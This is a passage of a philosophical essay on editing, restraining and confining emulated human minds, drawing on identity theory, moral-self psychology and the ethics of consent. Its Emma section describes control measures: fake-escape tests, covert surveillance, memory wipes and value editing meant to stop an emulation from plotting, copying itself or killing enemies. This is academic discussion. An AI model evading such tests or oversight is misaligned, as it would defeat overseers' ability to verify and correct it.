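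The kind man might use the same language to disown Victor's crimes. Parfit thinks people deserve less punishment as their connections to the criminal weaken. A Nobel Peace Prize winner who confessed at ninety to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty might deserve none. On this reasoning, the kind man would still deserve nearly all of Victor's punishment after a precise edit that kept 95 percent of his connections to Victor, even if nobody needed to lock him up for safety. A cruder edit that removed 60 percent of the connections would reduce the punishment he deserved, which would give criminals a strange reason to prefer it.

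### What a saved copy changes

Nobody is thinking Victor's thoughts while the copy that the operators saved before the edit sits on a disk. Asking whether he still exists then is a little like asking whether a watch exists while it lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf, another of Parfit's examples. People disagree about that, but agree that the owner gets the same watch back.

Williams considers a case closer to a saved mind, in which doctors extract the information from a man's brain, store it in a device while they repair or even renew the brain, and then put it back. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to insist that the man couldn't have his old memories afterwards. If a restored Victor would be Victor, the saved copy keeps open the possibility of bringing him back. But if nobody ever runs the copy, the only future experiences Victor can expect are the kind man's, so if the edit would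 kill him, the copy doesn't prevent it.

As long as the file stays on the disk, the kind man has no rival. If enough of Victor carries over, he is Victor's successor in the ordinary sense, the same person after treatment. If someone starts the saved copy as well, there are two people with a claim to be Victor, and the theories disagree about them:

- On the version of the psychological view that allows no rivals, neither man is Victor any longer.
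- Robert Nozick's theory, which he set out in 1981, gives the identity to whoever continues the original most closely. That would be the restored copy, so the kind man would become a second person, although he had been Victor until then.
- Some supporters of emulation, as McKenzie and colleagues report, think that each branch becomes a distinct person as soon as it splits off, so that deleting either would be a death.
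- Others think that identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

The first two answers make the kind man's identity depend on what a technician does with a file in another building. Williams objects to such reasoning in the case of the exchanged minds. He argues that if A has reason to fear a certain future person's pain, he can't lose that reason because of something that happens to somebody else. Parfit would agree that starting the second copy takes nothing important from the kind man, and would treat this as more evidence that identity is the wrong thing to worry about.

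The age of the saved copy matters more. Parfit describes taking sleeping pills that erased his memory of the time just before he fell asleep. He once found a letter under his razor that he had written to himself and could not remember writing. Nobody would say that a person had died during the night. If the operators ran a treated Victor for half an hour, disliked the result and restored the saved copy, the loss would be similar.

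A rollback after forty years would be very different. Parfit accepts that dying while a replica lives on is not nearly as good as ordinary survival if the two have led separate lives for forty years. By then the kind man would have friends, work and perhaps children that the saved Victor knew nothing about, and restoring Victor would destroy nearly all of that life. There is no particular day when restoring Victor changes from undoing an edit to killing someone, but it becomes a worse way to reverse the treatment with each year the kind man lives.

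If the operators had an overseer they trusted to restrain the saved Victor, they could start him and leave the kind man running, without killing anyone. Both men would then remember the same wedding, and Victor's wife would have to decide which of them, if either, was the man she married.

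## How people judge identity after a moral change

Victor's wife, the neighbours, officials and former victims would have to decide how to treat the kind man, and they are probably not philosophers. Psychologists have asked thousands of people whether someone is still the same person after a change in moral character. None of the experiments involved an emulation, but one used a story very like Victor's.

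### Which changes seem to matter most

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings. In one, Jim's mind was the same as before. In the other four, he had lost either the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his life, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

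The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind hadn't changed and 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects. Losing his memories or his desires raised it to 3.7, and losing his conscience raised it to 4.8, the only average above the neutral midpoint of 4. When participants explained their answers, 61 percent of those who had read about the lost conscience said that morality itself makes a person who he is, while only 34 percent of those who had read about amnesia said the same of memory.

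In another of their experiments, which is closer to trait removal, 209 more people imagined pills that would each permanently remove one trait and affect nothing else. They rated how much losing each of 62 traits would change a person, using a slider from 0 percent ("They're the same person as before") to 100 percent ("They're completely different now").

| What the pill removes | Average rated change |
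| --- | --- |
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |
| Pedophilia | 70.4% |
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Traumatic memories | 65.5% |
| Criminality | 64.8% |
| Empathy for others' suffering | 64.3% |
| Shyness | 57.3% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Craving for cigarettes | 38.9% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20.4% |

Among the moral traits, participants gave the highest ratings to psychopathy, pedophilia and criminality, which are also the traits an AI overseer would have the most reason to remove. Moral traits averaged 60.7 percent and memories 39.2 percent. Participants therefore thought the edits most likely to protect other people would also change the edited person the most.

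The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Participants disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for most traits, and they saw all 62 traits on one page, making it easy to compare them. Scores also varied widely between memories. Strohminger and Nichols think people care about a memory mainly when it connects someone to others, which would explain why time with parents scored far higher than riding a bike.

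The main finding has held up well. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they replicated it and extended the study to compare morality with ideology and religion. Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, review studies that found the same pattern in children aged eight to ten and in Buddhist monks in India. Psychopaths are the only group they know of that doesn't show it. The people most likely to face trait removal may therefore be the least likely to see their morals as central to who they are.

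### Becoming kinder or becoming crueller

Jim lost his conscience, whereas Victor would gain one. Tobia used the story of Phineas Gage to test whether the direction of the change matters. Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848, and his friends reportedly said afterward that he was "no longer Gage". Some of the 140 participants read that Phineas was extremely kind before the accident and enjoyed harming people after it. The others read that he enjoyed harming people before the accident and enjoyed helping them after it.

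Tobia wanted participants to think about numerical identity, so he described two people who disagree about what happened to Phineas. Art thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, while Bart thinks Phineas died and a different person exists now. Participants rated their view from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

The average was 2.61 when Phineas became kind and 3.26 when he became cruel, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). If the answers followed a bell curve, then in about 60 percent of random pairs, the person who read about the improvement would side more with Art than the person who read about the deterioration. Tobia found a similar gap among another 140 people who read about Parfit's Russian nobleman.

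On average, participants leaned towards Art's view that Phineas was still Phineas, even when he turned cruel, and they leaned further that way when he turned kind. If people judged Victor the same way, most would probably say that he had survived the edit.

According to Everett and colleagues' review, Molouki and Bartels also found that moral improvement disrupts identity less than moral decline, but Prinz and Nichols found that the direction of the change made no difference. It would be safer to rely on the general tendency to answer "same person" than on the difference between the two stories' results.

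### How a large change can leave the same person

People can consistently think that removing psychopathy changes someone by 73.6 percent and that a cruel man who becomes kind is the same man. Participants in the pill experiment judged how much a person had changed, while Tobia's participants judged whether one person had died and another had taken his place. A man might say that his sister has been a completely different person since she stopped drinking, without thinking that she is dead.

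Participants probably used the slider to say that Victor would be very different to live with, not to rate how much of him would survive. Suppose that cruelty accounts for five of his hundred psychological connections. If the ratings measured survival, each of those five would, strangely, have to count about 53 times as much as an ordinary connection for their removal to change him by 73.6 percent.

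The wording of the question also seems to matter. Participants tended to deny that Jim was "still Jim" after he lost his conscience, but to accept that Phineas was the same person after he turned cruel. The stories differ, so the comparison is rough, but people may be more willing to say that someone is no longer himself than to agree with Bart that the person has died.

Direction also makes less difference when people rate the amount of change. They rated removing psychopathy as a larger change than removing empathy, even though removing psychopathy is an improvement. In another experiment by Strohminger and Nichols, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. The seven unwelcome moral changes, such as becoming cruel, averaged about 65 percent, while the seven welcome ones, such as becoming honest, averaged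 about 60 percent.

The small preference for improvement may come from a belief that everyone is good deep down. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people whose behaviour had changed, such as a neglectful father, and asked participants whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self (the deepest part of their being) or from a surface self learned from others. Participants attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse.

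Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, as part of a study of 803 Americans. They found the same effect, still large but about half the size. On their measure, the direction of the change accounted for 20 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 39 percent in the original study.

This belief would let people accept that an edit had changed Victor enormously and still consider him Victor. They would think that the kind man had been there all along and that the operators had removed what was hiding him. But nothing known about the brain suggests that a kind Victor exists underneath the cruel one, so the operators would have to build his kindness out of whatever they found.

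The belief also seems to depend on who is judging. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that liberals and conservatives each tended to see a change towards their own side's values as an expression of someone's true self. The effect was small in the original study, at 0.04 on the same measure, but Lee and Feldman found a much larger one, at 0.35. If two observers see opposite changes as revealing the same man's true self, at least one is probably describing their own values.

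This should worry anyone who has to approve an edit, because operators who chose what to remove from an emulation would probably see the result as the real person, whether or not they had chosen well. The doctors who used brain stimulation to try to "cure" homosexuality could sincerely have believed that they were freeing the patient's real self. The link between morality and the true self also has limits. In *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits*, four studies with 2,911 participants suggest that people don't always think a life of moral excellence brings someone closest to their true self.

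### Whether people are really judging identity

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that experiments like the one about Jim measure similarity rather than identity. Jim without a conscience is unlike his old self, but he still has the same passport and debts. On this view, when participants say he isn't Jim, they mean only that he has changed a lot.

Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two kinds of sameness. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika made the difference clear to Lithuanian speakers, the speakers were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was numerically the same person. That supports the objection, although the experiment was about memory, not morals.

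Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to test the objection by asking about duties. People have duties to their own mother that they don't have to a stranger, and these don't normally disappear when she changes. If participants felt less duty to someone who had lost their conscience, that might show that the participants no longer saw them as the same person.

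Each of the 290 participants chose someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In the scenario, both patients then needed a drug, but there was only enough for one. When the operation had removed both patients' consciences, 23 percent of participants said they would save neither, compared with 5 percent when it had removed the patients' memories and 7 percent when it had left their minds unchanged.

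This doesn't prove much about identity. A participant might think the patient is still her brother but feel less need to save a man who no longer cares about anyone. In a second experiment, 288 people decided whether to look after one of the patients at home. This time, participants thought the patient's identity was about equally disrupted whether he had lost his conscience, lost his memories or kept his mind unchanged. The researchers couldn't explain why their earlier result did not recur.

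In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe points out that nobody would tell the changed Phineas that he can't withdraw money from Phineas's bank account. In one sense, people must think he is obviously Phineas, so Knobe asks what they mean when they say he isn't. He answers that "Phineas" works like "scientist". A physicist who runs experiments but ignores any evidence against her pet theory is a scientist in one sense, but people may say that in another sense she isn't truly one, because she has abandoned what science is about.

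Knobe gave 205 people Tobia's two stories and asked how much they agreed that the man after the accident is clearly still Phineas in a sense, but ultimately "not truly Phineas at all". On a scale where 7 meant complete agreement, the average was 5.5 when Phineas turned cruel and 4.6 when he turned kind. Answers varied widely for the story in which he turned kind, which Knobe would expect if people disagree about whether a cruel man is good deep down.

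Knobe's account fits the evidence better than the idea that people think Phineas has died. In one experiment he cites, people were more likely to say that a physics paper was no longer really the same paper when its authors cut the good sections than when they cut the bad ones, though nobody thinks a paper can die. He also reports a study by Brian Earp and colleagues about a woman with dementia who had signed instructions for her medical care. Participants were no less willing to have doctors follow those instructions if she had lost her good traits than if she had lost her bad ones.

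An experiment in Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* seems to suggest the opposite. In its scenario, John has given scientists personal data that only he can ask them to destroy. Brain surgery then changes his character, and the man who wakes up wants the data destroyed. Participants were more willing to accept that he was John, and could have the data destroyed, if he had become kind than if he had become cruel (2.77 against 3.80 on a 7-point scale).

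This suggests people might more readily let a kind Victor decide what happens to his old records, perhaps including the saved copy of his cruel self, than let a cruel man erase a kind one. But participants could not give separate answers about identity and the data. Anyone who simply didn't want a cruel man to destroy a kind man's records had to side with the view that John was dead.

People may not use a strict idea of identity. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, ran experiments with 1,525 people about accidents that split one person into two. Participants divided compensation money or settled an inheritance, and said which of the two was the original. They relied mostly on memory and personality, but many said both were the original, which numerical identity rules out.

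### Whether a majority could settle the question

Even if most people thought Victor had survived, they could be wrong. Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols reply that many questions about identity are decided by how people classify one another rather than by a hidden fact, so a survey can reveal what identity consists of. This is plausible for some purposes. If everyone treats the kind man as the owner of Victor's house, that may be all there is to owning it.

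It is less plausible for Victor's own question of whether he will feel the kind man's pain, because a vote couldn't change whether he feels it. The results also conflict if we treat them as facts about survival. Suppose that improvement preserves identity and deterioration destroys it. The operators make Victor kind, then reverse the edit exactly. The kind man was Victor, but the restored man isn't the kind man, so the restored man can't be Victor, even though he is exactly like Victor was before the edit.

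Tobia finds a similar pattern in the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, whose hero becomes brilliant after an operation and then returns to his original level. He leaves open whether the direction of a change is part of identity or whether it biases people's intuitions, making them poor evidence. The reversed edit makes bias seem more likely. The surveys can still predict how people would treat an altered emulation, and a government would need to know that whichever theory of identity is true.

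### Whether people would take such a pill

Most people seem reluctant to change their own moral character with a drug. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people about pills that would improve various traits. Participants were least willing to improve the traits they considered most fundamental to who they were, above all kindness and empathy. They were more interested in such a pill when an advertisement presented it as helping them be who they already were.

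Jessie Sun and Goodwin later found that people don't particularly want to become more moral, partly because they think they are moral enough already. The participants were mostly ordinary people considering whether to become a little kinder, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a dangerous person would accept a large change. The advertisement's effect suggests that operators could attract more volunteers by saying the edit would reveal their true selves, a claim that nobody could check.

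### How families might receive an altered relative

The best evidence about how families judge identity comes from real illness. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives of patients how much the patient still seemed like the same person. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. The study included 248 relatives, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*.

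Of the diseases compared, frontotemporal dementia, which affects conduct early, made patients seem the most changed to their relatives. Damage to moral traits explained most of the loss of identity that relatives reported, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. Relationships also suffered more when the patient seemed to have become someone else. The relatives had lived with the people they were judging, so their answers deserve more weight than a stranger's opinion of Jim.

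All these patients were getting worse, however, whereas Victor's family would see him improve. His wife might well accept the kind man, particularly if she had always believed that he was good underneath. But if a botched edit left his memory perfect and took away his affection for his daughter, his family might feel that they had lost him. Operators who wanted relatives to accept an altered emulation should therefore test its warmth, honesty and loyalty at least as carefully as its memory.

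In an unpublished experiment that Everett and colleagues describe in their review, a friend seemed more like a different person after becoming less moral, but an enemy did after becoming more moral. Victor's wife might therefore say that he was finally himself, while a woman he had injured might feel that the man who owed her an apology no longer existed.

The public might also prefer alteration to restraint. The same review reports a study by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Jesse Prinz in which people making parole decisions were more willing to release offenders whose moral values had changed than offenders who had changed only their behaviour. An overseer that blocked Martin's attempts to kill Owen would change only what he did. People might trust him less than a version of him whose values the operators had rewritten last week, even if the overseer had worked perfectly for twenty years.

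## Consent and the right not to be altered

Even if everyone trusted the new Martin more than the old one, the old one might have refused the edit. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making an emulation safe could wrong it in at least ten ways. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation whose makers test, deceive, erase and adjust her until she is fit to sell.

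### How Emma's makers make her safe

The story is set in 2080. A company called OpenMind has scanned the brains of thousands of volunteers, and Emma starts as a rough average of them. At first she is too incoherent to believe or want anything. After technicians adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles a dream or a psychosis. She needs about another million years before she can think clearly.

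OpenMind then tests her values by putting her in virtual situations where her goals conflict with humanity's interests. It often lets her believe that she has escaped into the real world and has chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the staff erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They regularly erase her memory even when she behaves well, so that she has no time to plot.

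The staff also make unwanted thoughts stressful or frightening until she stops having them, and adjust her so that her new values feel like her own. They put her through betrayal, exclusion and bereavement to see whether those values hold. As a precaution, they also give her a strong aversion to thinking about her own values. Emma experiences all this as about ten million years, in just under two calendar years. After another ten billion years of testing with many copies, OpenMind sells her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

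Bradley and Saad don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of this. Emma's story shows how many wrongs safety work could involve, and five of them bear directly on alteration:

- **Brainwashing.** When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. Nobody gives her a reason to change her mind.
- **Deception.** A test of how she would behave outside the laboratory works only if she thinks she is outside it.
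- **Surveillance.** OpenMind wants to know what she thinks when nobody is watching, so it has to watch her secretly.
- **Stunting.** OpenMind limits her ability to seek power, improve herself and revise her values, mostly for other people's benefit.
- **Destruction.** The staff delete whole versions of Emma along the way, and each may have been a person.

The other five are creating her for use, making her suffer, exploiting her labour, confining her and giving her no political voice. Bradley and Saad add that a mind made in such a strange way might also suffer harms that no human can imagine.

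OpenMind might plead self-defence. Bradley and Saad answer that Emma threatens nobody while in the laboratory, and they compare deleting her to assassinating innocent scientists for having abilities they might misuse. She would be dangerous if OpenMind released her untested, but OpenMind created that danger knowingly.

### A good life overall, or a greater evil avoided

OpenMind could also argue that Emma's life is good overall, perhaps because it gives her enough pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most shoppers won't pay extra for meat from animals that had happy lives. They also deny that giving Emma a good life would excuse the wrongs. In an example they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, someone who once helped a colleague get a large pay rise still has no right to punch her in the nose. And pleasure given to the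 final Emma doesn't benefit the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

OpenMind's other defence is that the alternative would be worse, because a less scrupulous company might win the race or an unsafe emulation might take power from humanity. Bradley and Saad point out that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by appealing to the greater good. They add that the argument about rivals is self-fulfilling, because if every company acts on it, together they create the race they fear.

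This seems a good answer to a company deciding whether to build Emma. It works less well once a dangerous emulation exists, because refusing to alter it doesn't undo its creation. Bradley and Saad accept that we would have strong reason to align such systems if anyone created them. They therefore conclude that developers should delay creating them until these ethical problems are solved. They suggest a worldwide moratorium but concede it may be unrealistic, so they also propose bans on certain designs, taxes on mistreatment, research funding and legal protection.

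Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification for the process, given how long it lasts and how many copies go through it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on being certain that she is conscious.

### Which wrongs would apply to a volunteer

Emma is not an upload of anyone and had no life before OpenMind started work, so nobody could have asked for her consent. Martin had forty years of his own values and friendships before his scan, and he could have agreed to it or refused.

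His agreement would remove or lessen some of the wrongs. He asked for his emulation to exist, and he could accept surveillance in advance, much as some offenders accept an electronic tag. He could even agree to a kind of deception, as patients in drug trials agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. That seems reasonable for a month of tests, but it is harder to believe that anyone could agree to a lifetime in which any new friend might be a test.

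Martin's signed consent would be a weaker justification for deleting the versions of him that failed. Each would remember signing the form, but one that had run for a month might no longer want operators to delete him, just as some soldiers who volunteer change their minds once the fighting starts.

Brainwashing could be worse for Martin, an uploaded person, than for Emma, a composite. Emma's makers give her values when she has none, which is at least a little like raising a child, but Martin's operators would be replacing values he already had. If he had asked for the same edit, it would be closer to therapy. Consent therefore matters more for an uploaded person than for a composite, and it is also easier to get.

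### Three times to ask

The obvious time to ask for consent is before the scan, when no edit could have influenced the person's answer. But they don't yet know what life as an emulation is like, and the agreement may take effect decades later, when they want something else. Bradley and Saad also think treatment mainly for other people's benefit needs stronger evidence of consent than ordinary medicine does. Doctors check consent much more carefully when someone offers a kidney to a stranger than when a patient agrees to have a bad tooth removed.

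If operators ask for consent after the edit, the edit may have produced the answer. Emma would say she is happy to work for nothing, because OpenMind made her happy to. Müller and Rotter (2017), in *Neurotechnology*, raise the same problem about a patient much like the Dutch man whose brain stimulator made him manic. Their patient felt wonderful with the stimulation, but his family no longer recognised him. Müller and Rotter ask which of his two states counts when doctors need his consent. The Dutch man's doctors asked him with the stimulator off. That is sensible when a treatment impairs judgement, but an altered Martin might reason at least as well as he did before.

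Some philosophers think a mind designed to want its treatment might not be wronged by it. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers give it a deep desire to plunge into the sun for science, which it does joyfully. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody could build Emma with such values from the start, because training them into her is the process that needs consent. They also think anyone with built-in values should have a chance to reconsider them, and OpenMind trains Emma not to reconsider hers.

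Operators could also agree to run an upload only if it consents to alteration. A similar offer to prisoners has long been debated. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, quotes Kari Vanderzyl, who argued that offering castration instead of a long prison sentence is "inherently coercive". The usual reply is that pressure alone doesn't make consent invalid. People with cancer agree to dreadful treatments because the alternative is death, and nobody thinks their surgeons have coerced them.

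Whether such an offer is coercive seems to depend on what the person was entitled to anyway. If the operators tell a healthy woman before the scan that they run only altered minds, she can walk away. A dying woman has a much worse alternative, but the operators did not cause her illness. If they announce the condition only after the scan has destroyed a person's brain, they are threatening to withhold a life they promised that person. They should therefore state every condition before the scan, including what they will do if the emulation turns out to be dangerous.

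Telling people early wouldn't make every condition fair, however. If uploading became the usual way to avoid death, a company that ran only obedient minds could get millions of people to consent with full knowledge of its terms.

### Advance agreements in psychiatry

Some people with severe, recurring mental illness already make self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, in which they instruct doctors to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future episode. Gergel and Owen (2015) describe this as a form of self-determination, in which patients use what they have learned from past episodes to limit the harm from the next.

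In a survey conducted with the charity Bipolar UK, 82 percent of the 565 people who explained their views were in favour of the idea, mostly because they knew that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. A researcher at Ruhr-Universität Bochum expects patients to spend less time in hospital if doctors admit them at the start of a crisis.

Martin's case differs in ways that weaken the comparison. The patient has been ill before and knows what he is refusing to go through again, but Martin has never been an emulation or had an edited mind. The patient's episode also ends, so a month later he can say whether the doctors did the right thing and revoke the directive if he thinks they didn't. After a permanent edit, only the edited Martin can be asked whether the operators did the right thing.

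These agreements are therefore a better model for restraint than for trait removal. Martin could sign a directive telling an overseer to pause him if he ever tried to buy a weapon, even if he objected eloquently. That would protect Owen, and Martin could review the agreement a week later with the same mind that had signed it. A directive would also suit an emulation with bipolar disorder, whose operators might end a manic episode by adjusting its brain chemistry and then let the emulation judge the result.

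### Keeping the original

Permanent edits might be more acceptable under a stricter rule that let operators remove a trait only after saving the original mind and giving the person a right to return to it. Operators could then correct mistakes, and they might take more care if they knew that the original could one day read their notes and object.

But the altered man might never use the right. If the edit worked, he would be glad of it and would no more want to become cruel again than most people want to become cruel. The saved version of him from before the edit might object strongly, but it can't ask for anything while it is only a stored file.

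Suppose the operators edited Martin and let the edited version live for a month. They could then give the unedited Martin a say by starting his saved copy and showing him a record of that month. He would know the results of the edit without having been changed by it, which is impossible for a psychiatric patient. If he approved, that would be the best evidence of consent anyone could get. If he were horrified, the operators would have to keep both versions, with the unedited one under guard.

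Bradley and Saad argue that backups would reduce the risk of wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation. They also ask how often Emma's makers should save her, and what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. The month-long trial raises a similar problem, because each consultation starts a person whom somebody then has to look after, pause or delete. The operators would also learn little from repeating it, since the same saved man with the same evidence would presumably give much the same answer.

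A right of return would need limits to be safe. Otherwise Victor could agree to be made kind, wait for the overseer to relax its controls, and then ask for his cruelty back. Anyone who reversed the edit would have to go back under the restraints he had before it. The longer he waited, the more the new man would lose by going back, so a review after a month and another after a year would probably do more good than a permanent right.

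### Compulsory treatment of offenders

All this assumes that the emulation's agreement is necessary. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, uses "neurocorrective" for a drug or other direct intervention in the brain that a criminal justice system imposes to rehabilitate an offender. *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’* describes two in current use. British courts can order some offenders to take a substitute for the drug they are addicted to, and some American and European jurisdictions can require sex offenders to take drugs that suppress their sex drive.

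In his 2014 paper, Douglas challenges the assumption that such treatment always needs consent. He notes that locking up an innocent person would be a grave wrong, but most people think a serious crime makes the offender liable to imprisonment. He imagines "minimal incarceration", in which prisoners are as safe and healthy as anyone else and can study and take part in politics, but can't leave. He asks why an offender who can become liable to years of that can't also become liable to an injection with mild side effects.

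The natural answer is that an injection violates the body and a locked door doesn't. Douglas replies that people also have a right to move about and see their friends, and prison overrides it. The answer works only if it takes a worse crime to lose the right to bodily integrity than to lose freedom of movement. He looks for a reason to believe this and finds none that is convincing:

- **Intuition.** Jill and Jane each carry a deadly new strain of Ebola. Officials can stop the spread only by quarantining Jill for three months or by giving Jane one safe injection, and both women refuse. It isn't clear that Jane's injection needs the stronger justification.
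- **Harm.** Even a humane prison ends careers and strains marriages, whereas many drugs have only minor side effects.
- **Respect for agency.** Both measures ignore what the person wants, and isolation can also damage the mind.

*Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?* points out that Douglas assumes without argument that minimal incarceration is justified. Someone who rejects that assumption could reject the injection too. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* notes that many countries permit compulsory quarantine but forbid compulsory medical treatment, perhaps because they consider bodily integrity more important than freedom of movement. It adds that this ranking isn't obviously right, since people need to move freely to keep up their closest relationships.

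Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an emulation. An operator who edits Martin doesn't touch a body, which removes the best-established objection to compulsory treatment. The remaining objection is that the edit violates a right to mental integrity, which Douglas calls the most promising reply to his own argument. In 2014 he thought that philosophers had hardly begun to work out whether this right exists.

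### A right against interference with the mind

Legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed such a right that same year. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, quote their complaint that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. Bublitz and Merkel imagine a government that could change people's desires and beliefs painlessly, without harming their bodies. This power is much like the one an emulation's operator would have. Bublitz and Merkel think it obvious that no government should be free to use it, and conclude that people must have a right against it.

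Douglas and Forsberg think this conclusion is premature, since the reason for a government to stay out of people's minds might simply be that interfering would do more harm than good. They instead compare two cases. In one, a barista slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks sad; in the other, the drug is a mild asthma medication and the customer looks wheezy. The drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way. A duty not to interfere with people's minds would explain the difference.

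A right not to be altered can't forbid all influence, because that would rule out even arguing with someone. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against some of the processes that change a person's mind without responding to reasons for the change. He thinks the clearest violation is physically modulating someone's brain without consent. Rewriting Martin's parameters would presumably violate this right, as would the God Machine's changes to his decisions, but blocking his messages would not.

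Even if Martin has this right, he might lose some of its protection by committing a crime, as prisoners lose some of their freedom of movement. But prisoners keep other rights, such as the right not to be tortured. There is a fair case that the right not to be altered should also survive a conviction, because an edit could take away an offender's ability to judge how he is treated.

Elizabeth Shaw makes a different objection, that compulsory treatment expresses disrespect for the offender. De Marco and Douglas (2021), in *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives*, reply that it needn't express disrespect, and that where it does, the appeal to disrespect may add nothing to the case against it. *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’* argues that treatment without consent must at least benefit the recipient. Withholding treatment can also wrong an offender.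 *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that offenders have a moral right to be offered it. A violent man who hated his own temper could reasonably resent an operator who had a cure and kept him locked up instead of offering it.

Douglas's 2014 argument covers only people who have committed crimes. Martin has been planning a crime but hasn't committed one. Jill is a closer comparison because officials confine her for the danger she poses, not for anything she did.

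### Whether the altered person still owes the debt

Tesink (2025), in *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*, argues that successful treatment may make further punishment unjust. Under most theories of punishment, nobody should suffer more than they deserve, and what they deserve depends partly on how much they are to blame. Tesink builds on Parfit's idea that a person becomes less to blame for a crime as their connections to the self who committed it weaken. In her example, a violent man sentenced to ten years accepts a treatment that changes him significantly, then has to serve the rest of a sentence that a judge fitted to his earlier self.

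On her account, even a precise edit that kept nearly all of Victor's connections could remove much of his blame, because it would target the traits that made him blameworthy, such as his aggression and lack of empathy.

She gives no formula for the new sentence. Suppose the man has served two of his ten years when the treatment halves his blame. He has three years left if the limit on the whole sentence falls to five, or four if only the remaining eight years are halved. Parole boards wouldn't calculate either figure, because they mostly ask whether someone is still dangerous. Judges could avoid the problem by postponing treatment until the end of the sentence, but Tesink objects that this would delay rehabilitation and deny help to prisoners who want it.

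Some philosophers hold that blame is fixed at the moment of the crime. Tesink answers that the punishment would still fall partly on someone only weakly connected to the criminal. But a botched treatment that made the man crueller would also weaken that connection, and it would be strange to release him early for that. Her point about the traits behind the crime avoids this problem, though it sounds more like an ordinary reason for leniency toward someone who has reformed than a reason to think he no longer deserves the punishment.

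If Tesink is right, a large compulsory edit also undermines its own justification. The state may alter Victor only because he committed a crime, but the person who has to live with the result is a kind man who, on her account, is less to blame for the crime. The kind man might still owe Victor's victims compensation and an honest account of what happened, even if he no longer deserved prison, just as an heir who had no part in a fraud may have to return the money.

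### Confinement, pausing or alteration

When lighter restraint isn't enough, operators have to choose between confining a dangerous emulation, pausing it and altering it. Confinement is easier to make humane in software than in a building. Real prisons, with their overcrowding and assaults, hardly match Douglas's minimal incarceration, but an emulation could have a spacious virtual town, visitors, a library and no violent cellmate. Bradley and Saad would object that imprisoning innocent people is wrong however much freedom they have inside. This objection applies to Martin, and especially to anyone a test has flagged by mistake.

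A life sentence could also be far longer than a human one. An emulation doesn't age unless its software makes it, so Martin might be in his town for centuries. The operators could run him at a hundredth of normal speed, so that fifty calendar years would feel like six months, but he would come out to find most of his friends dead.

Pausing Martin is the extreme case. He wouldn't suffer, and his mind would stay exactly as it was. But he would have no life either, and he couldn't appeal, write to a newspaper or otherwise press his case, so his jailers would have little reason to hurry. An indefinite pause is easiest to defend when the prisoner chooses it, for example by asking the operators to wake him when they have a safer treatment.

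Martin might lose much less from a small edit than from any of this. He would lose his vengefulness but keep his freedom, his friends and nearly everything else about himself, and many people would accept that. If a court could justly confine him anyway, offering him the edit instead would give him another option, and the pressure on him wouldn't make his consent worthless.

If he refuses the edit, confinement seems the lesser wrong. He could still choose the edit later, but once edited he probably wouldn't ask to have it reversed, even if it was a mistake. Mistakes would be common, since even the hypothetical screening test flagged eleven safe people for every dangerous one. A court could release those eleven from confinement and pay them damages, but if someone had edited them instead, they might remain grateful for it for the rest of their lives.

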